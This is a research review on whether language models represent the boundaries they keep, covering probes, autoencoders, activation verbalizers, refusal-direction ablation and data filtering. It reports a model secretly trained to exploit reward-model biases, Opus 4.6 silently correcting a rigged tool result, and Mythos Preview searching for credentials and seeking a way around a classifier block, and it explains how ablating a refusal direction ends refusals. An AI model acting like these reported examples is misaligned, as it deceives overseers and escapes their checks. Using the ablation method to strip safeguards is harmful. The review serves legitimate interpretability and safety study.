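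### Weaknesses of the tools, and replies

A probe can read information that the model never uses. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* describes this in a model with about 600,000 parameters that adds three-digit numbers. Simple probes could read the digits of the answer perfectly. The experimenter then copied activations from one calculation into another to see which changed the answer. Some of the promising ones failed when retested on new examples. If this happens in addition, where the correct answer is always known, we should be at least as doubtful of probes for something as vague as a boundary.

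Feature labels are guesses based on examples, and in a real transcript the feature may be active for another reason. An autoencoder also tends to learn concepts that are common in its training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that its trainers had secretly taught to exploit the known biases of the system that scores its answers. An autoencoder trained on general text had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. A company's particular rule may likewise have no feature of its own. Breaking it might then activate the nearest general feature, such as "policy violation", which would look like a representation of the rule.

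Activation verbalizers can invent things, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizer's rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Its tendency to describe thoughts also comes partly from its training. Before the main training, it learned from summaries by another model, whose prompt asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at a given point. The researchers say that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". A description such as "cleanup to avoid detection" might therefore present a pattern in the text as a motive.

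A verbalizer's output can also reflect the topic of a conversation rather than the model's state. When the researchers used one to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and both were about designing tests. Likewise, a description that mentions a violation could come from a session that only discusses violations.

The best reply to these objections is agreement between methods that fail in different ways. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features affect an output, supported the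 view that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found strong agreement between the verbalizer's descriptions and autoencoder features, though they say this is hard to measure precisely.

Agreement between an autoencoder and a verbalizer is limited evidence because both tools interpret the same activations. If an activation represents the topic of violations, both may indicate a violation. Their agreement makes it less likely that a description is invented, but it doesn't show whether the activation represents a rule or something correlated with it.

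Causal tests can provide stronger evidence if the change they predict is specific to the content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a hidden instruction said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then edited the verbalizer's description to say that even numbers earned a penalty. They used the second model, which rebuilds activations from descriptions, to convert the edit into a vector, and added it at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. A general push toward refusal or confusion wouldn't be expected to have this effect.

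This was a toy experiment, and the model's behavior depended on small details of the prompt. A similar edit to change the model's planned rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time. But the method suggests a stricter test for boundaries. If researchers changed "forbidden" to "allowed" in a description and the model then took the action, while its other judgments stayed the same, the signal would be much harder to explain as a topic or a tone.

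### The same act, permitted and forbidden

To show that a model represents a rule itself, an experiment would need to vary the rule and hold everything else constant. Suppose an assistant can open two folders of ordinary sales reports, A and B. In half of the trials, its instructions allow it to read A but not B, and in the other half, B but not A. The user then asks for a report from one of the folders.

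| | User asks for a report from A | User asks for a report from B |
|---|---|---|
| A allowed, B forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| B allowed, A forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

Every request appears equally often as permitted and as forbidden, both versions of the instructions use the same words, and no report is harmful. A signal for dangerous words, topic or harm would therefore be the same in the permitted and forbidden cases. A signal for the wording of the instructions alone would not distinguish these cases either, because whether a request is permitted depends on the instructions and the request together.

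The signal might also reflect only the style of the coming reply, since the model would normally decline the forbidden requests. Testing this needs a separate control. One option is to ask the model whether the request breaks its instructions, so that "Certainly" means forbidden and "No" means permitted, much as in the reply inversion task. Another is to include trials in which the model reads the forbidden folder anyway. If the signal still marks those requests as forbidden, it can't be just a sign of the coming refusal.

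The researchers would also need to show that the signal isn't specific to folders. They could compute the direction from these trials and test it on a model acting as a shop assistant that may discuss one brand of shoes but not another. They would also change the signal from "forbidden" to "permitted" for a single request, and check that the model fulfils that request without becoming more willing to break its other rules. Running the same trials on the base model would show how much post-training contributed to the signal.

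No one appears to have run this experiment in full. Sadhu and colleagues' benchmark has the same crossed design, but it tests detectors that judge written cases rather than a model deciding what it may do. The access-control work varies the permissions and keeps the query fixed, but a shift in activations could still come from the permission text. Schwarz keeps the topic the same and changes the requested action, but does not test actual authorization. In the forbidden-answer episode, the signals changed within one transcript, but the situation changed too, because the model had just come across the answer.

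## What follows when removing the refusal signal ends refusal

Researchers can remove the refusal signal and see what happens without knowing what it stands for. In the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested, refusal of harmful requests largely ended. The five readings divide again over what this shows, because it invites an argument with a much larger conclusion:

1. When researchers remove the signal, the model stops refusing.
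2. So the signal encoded the boundary.
3. So a model respects a boundary by representing it.

Arditi and colleagues claim only the first of these steps. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that went further and interpreted the removal as making the model mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, which is one version of the second step.

### What the model loses

After the removal, the model helps with requests that it used to decline. Any of three losses would have this effect:

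- the disposition to decline: the model still registers that the request is harmful and disallowed, but this no longer leads to a refusal;
- the judgment of harm: a request for a firebomb now registers like a request for a cake, so there is nothing to decline;
- the knowledge that the request is disallowed: the model registers the danger, but not that it is supposed to decline.

The refusal rate falls in each case, so it can't separate them. Researchers have to test something else in the altered model.

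Reblitz-Richardson has come closest to doing this. He gave three models 48 scenarios and had them choose between fixed moral verdicts, before and after he removed each model's refusal direction. One of them was OLMo-3, whose moral judgments barely changed when it stopped refusing. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused and the percentage of scenarios it judged correctly.

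| Model | Refused, before | Refused, after | Judged correctly, before | Judged correctly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5 | 0 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 0 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 47.5 | 75 | 60.4 |

Each scenario is worth about 2 points, so OLMo got two more right after the removal and Qwen got three fewer. Both models stopped refusing altogether but could still tell right from wrong about as well as before. This fits the loss of a disposition to refuse much better than the loss of the ability to judge right from wrong.

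Llama, by contrast, got seven fewer scenarios right, while removing random directions of the same size left its score at about 75%. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction at half strength, Llama already got four fewer right but still refused 90% of the harmful requests. If the removal took away only a disposition to decline, Llama's moral judgment should not have worsened, especially while it still refused most harmful requests.

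He attributes the difference to what refusal depends on in each model. He took pairs of matched requests with opposite moral verdicts, copied activations from one request into the other, and measured how far the model's refusal and judgment signals moved. He then copied only the part of the activations that lies along directions for moral content. In OLMo, this part accounted for 66% of the full effect on judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo seems to depend on little more than harm. In Llama, the same part accounted for 79% of the effect on judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal. Removing a refusal direction computed in Llama would therefore also remove some moral content. The OLMo figures rest on 42 pairs, and his interval for a closely related difference includes zero, so the contrast between the two models is only suggestive.

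The scenarios also concern right and wrong in general. Reblitz-Richardson didn't ask the models whether the request they had just answered was harmful, so a model could pass his test and still misjudge the firebomb request.

The evidence on whether models still judge requests harmful comes from interventions other than ablation. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction, the models still said that harmful requests could cause harm. But subtraction preserves the differences between activations along that direction, while ablation erases them. A harm judgment that partly depended on those differences could survive subtraction and fail after ablation.

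Fine-tuning that weakens refusal also seems to leave information about harm in place. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful instructions with harmful answers. Probes in the late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 97%. These probes were trained after the fine-tuning, so the result shows that the information was still readable, but not that the models still used it. Wang, Wei and colleagues showed that a new probe can also learn wording instead of harm.

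Partial removal gives more direct evidence of what remains, because the effects appear in the model's own text. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divides the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B into components and removes them separately. Removing one component changed the replies to harmful requests from 100% formal refusals to 75% formal refusals, 15% softer deflections and 10% neither. Instead of "I cannot", the model often wrote that the request was dangerous, or discussed its legality and risks without giving the harmful content. Those replies still assessed the danger without the formal wording of a refusal. The experiment removed only parts of the direction, so it doesn't show what a full removal would leave.

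There is very little evidence about whether a model still knows that a request is disallowed after the refusal direction is removed. The main evidence is one conversation in which Llama 3 8B, after ablation, still said it would reject the firebomb request but gave a reason that made no sense. If the direction carries moral content in Llama 3, as it seems to in Llama 3.1, losing that content could explain the bad reason.

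The evidence best supports the view that models lose their disposition to refuse when the refusal signal is removed, and that at least one model family also loses some moral judgment. Almost no work has tested whether the models still know the rule.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked a model, after full ablation, whether the requests it now answers are harmful and whether its rules allow them. Researchers could give a model the same harmful requests before and after ablation and ask, in separate conversations, "Could this request cause harm?" and "Do your rules allow you to help with this?" Each possible loss would produce a different pattern of answers after ablation.

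| What the removal took away | Helps with the request | Could it cause harm? | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disposition to decline | Yes | "Yes" | "No" |
| The judgment of harm | Yes | "No" | Probably "Yes" |
| The knowledge that it is disallowed | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Removing the refusal direction may make the model more agreeable in general, so "Yes" should mean that the request is safe in half of the trials and harmful in the other half. Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting this direction tended to produce "Certainly" even for harmless requests. Removing random directions would show how much of any change comes from disturbing the model at all.

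Some trials should use a harmless request that the prompt forbids, such as a question about a competitor's products. A model that had lost only its ability to judge harm should still refuse it.

The five views predict different results:

- If one direction carries the whole boundary, the answers about harm and about the rules should both change when refusal ends.
- If judging harm and declining are separate, the verdict on harm should stay the same.
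- If refusal has many parts, removing a direction computed from safety refusals should leave the ban on discussing competitors largely in force.
- If models know how they behave, an ablated model asked "Would you help with this?" should now say yes, even if it adds that it isn't supposed to. A model that only repeats what people expect of AI assistants would still say no.
- If models represent a rule while breaking it, a feature such as "policy violation" should be active while the ablated model writes the forbidden answer.

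There is some precedent from fine-tuning for the change in self-description. After Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to change its behavior, its predictions about itself matched the new behavior more often than the old. But a model might not adjust its self-description the same way after an ablation.

### Dependence and content

Even if removing the direction eliminated refusal, the verdict on harm and the stated rule together, that alone would not show that the direction had encoded the boundary.

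If removing the refusal signal ends refusal, then refusal depends on that signal, but the signal may not contain the rule for what to refuse. A smoke alarm, for example, goes silent if you cut its wire or remove its battery, bell or detector. It depends on all four parts, but only the detector contains the threshold for how much smoke counts as a fire.

Still, the current in the wire of a working alarm represents smoke, even in the narrowest of the senses that Baker and colleagues distinguish. It flows when there is enough smoke, so it carries information about smoke, and the alarm uses that information to ring the bell. Similarly, the refusal signal may represent a decision about the request, roughly "decline this one", without containing whatever the earlier layers used to reach it.

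The refusal direction doesn't produce the model's verdicts alone, so it doesn't draw the boundary by itself, even if we accept the second step and grant that a signal draws a boundary by giving the right verdict on every request. Wang, Wang and colleagues could end refusal in many languages by removing the same direction from Llama 3.1 8B, yet the model normally refuses far more harmful requests in English than in Yoruba. Something upstream of the direction must therefore determine where the boundary falls.

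The analogy with a wire fails in three ways, and each makes the ablation results harder to interpret.

A direction may carry several concepts, so ablating it can remove more than the push to refuse. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first tracking harm and the second the push to refuse, and the direction the researchers find is a mixture, (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request has the activation (5, 5). Its component along the direction is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, so ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). This removes the push to refuse and most of the harm signal. An experimenter who only counts refusals sees them end but can't tell which loss ended them. Llama's drop in moral judgment looks like a case where ablation removed more than the push to refuse.

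Researchers find the refusal direction partly by seeing what removing it does. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions, from different layers and positions, and kept the one that best ended refusal when removed and caused it when added, with little change to other behavior. Tests on new requests confirmed the effect on refusal. But the selection rule doesn't measure what a direction represents, and it favors directions whose removal has few side effects. It is therefore likely to favor a signal close to the final decision to refuse over a broad representation of harm that the model uses for many other purposes. This makes it not very surprising when other abilities survive the removal.

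The choice of test requests can also inflate the effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues note that the fall in safety refusals after ablation is partly expected, because they tested only requests the model had already refused. They present their interventions as tests of whether directions are relevant to refusal, not as proof that refusal works through them.

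Finally, a network may have backup features for refusal. Joad and colleagues describe work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones. In a model with such backups, removing a signal that normally produces refusals might change little. So a model that still refuses after an ablation may have been using the removed signal beforehand.

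Removing the refusal direction does not always end refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from OLMo-3 in a different way, 33 of the model's decisions on 100 harmful requests shifted toward refusal and only 17 toward compliance. Random directions of the same size changed none of the decisions, so the refusal direction clearly affects them.

In OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, he found no single direction whose removal ended refusal while keeping the text coherent. Removing one direction changed 4% of refusals, and removing another ended 88% of them, but only by making the text incoherent. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports a larger effect, with more harmful answers after removal in all four reasoning models tested, including GPT-OSS-20B. But removal was less reliable than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning tasks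 by 5–30%, so the fall in refusals may partly reflect damaged reasoning.

GPT-OSS still declines harmful requests, and its refusals are spread over many parts of the model. If a model needed one removable signal to represent a boundary, this spread alone would mean that GPT-OSS doesn't represent its boundary, which seems wrong.

### From some models to every model

If the direction in those 13 chat models did encode the boundary, that would show how those models keep to it. It wouldn't show that every system that keeps to a boundary does so by representing it, just as finding that some birds navigate by the stars doesn't show that all birds do.

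A system can stay within a boundary in at least three ways. It may recognize a forbidden action and decline it, never consider the action, or not know how to carry it out. The refusal experiments study the first of these.

People often follow a rule without considering breaking it. Most shoppers, for example, pay for their groceries without thinking about the law against theft. Something similar may have happened when Anthropic suppressed the "unsafe" feature in Mythos Preview, and the model worked on its task by ordinary means without considering a search for credentials. Because the researchers caused this, it doesn't show how often models behave this way without such intervention.

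The clearest evidence about missing knowledge comes from O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and dangerous applications) left the models' general abilities intact. Their scores on tests of knowledge about biological threats stayed low through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore that knowledge.

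If a model's pretraining data was filtered to exclude dangerous biology, removing its refusal signal might stop it from declining questions on the subject, but it would still lack most of the knowledge to answer them. An ordinary chat model already has that knowledge and only has to stop declining. This is one reason filtering is harder to undo than safeguards that developers add after pretraining. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation.

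The protein study is an even clearer example, because its models don't converse. They learn to predict sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a language model predicts words. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at viral proteins but no worse at others. Their abilities largely follow the boundary the developers drew, but they have no requests to judge and no refusal to remove, and it is implausible that they represent viral proteins as off limits.

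If "respect" means "recognize and decline", the third step is true by definition, because any system that respects a boundary must then represent it. That is a reasonable use of the word, and one could use it to object that these models merely can't cross a boundary, whereas respecting a rule means acting on it. But the claim then wouldn't help developers predict which systems will stay within their limits, which is usually what they want to know.

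However, filtering works only where the boundary coincides with a body of knowledge that developers can leave out of the training data. An assistant that shouldn't give out an ex-partner's address needs to be able to give out a restaurant's, and both take the same skill. Filtering also doesn't teach a model to decline anything, so it would give the model no reason to stop if a user pasted the missing biology into the prompt.

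General-purpose agents are the hardest case for anyone who denies that representation is necessary. The same command to delete a file may do what the user asked or destroy a colleague's work. An agent that didn't know how to delete files, or never considered it, would fail at the permitted deletions, and its developers can't list every forbidden one in advance. To stay within the boundary in situations unlike any in its training, the agent has to behave differently depending on whether a particular deletion is allowed. The natural explanation would be an internal state that tracks whether a deletion is allowed, by the same reasoning that Yetman applies to the squirrel and the bird feeder.

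This reply is convincing for an agent that reliably keeps to its limits in new situations. It is weaker as a claim about existing agents, since models failed to do this in the Anthropic episodes. Other safeguards can also partly substitute for recognizing what is forbidden. An agent that asked the user before every irreversible step would avoid many forbidden actions without recognizing them as forbidden, but it would have to recognize which steps are irreversible and would constantly interrupt the user. Software outside the agent could also enforce the rule, as the safety classifier did when it blocked Mythos Preview, but that model then looked for a way around the block.

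The agent may also need to track only something narrower than a rule. For the deletions, it might only need to represent whether the user approved them, which it could do without representing anything as forbidden.

This argument rests on the variety of situations an agent faces, not on ablation. If it is right, the agent needs an internal state that recognizes forbidden cases. That state could survive if removing the refusal signal takes away only the disposition to decline. A model that had stopped refusing could then still recognize every request it used to decline.
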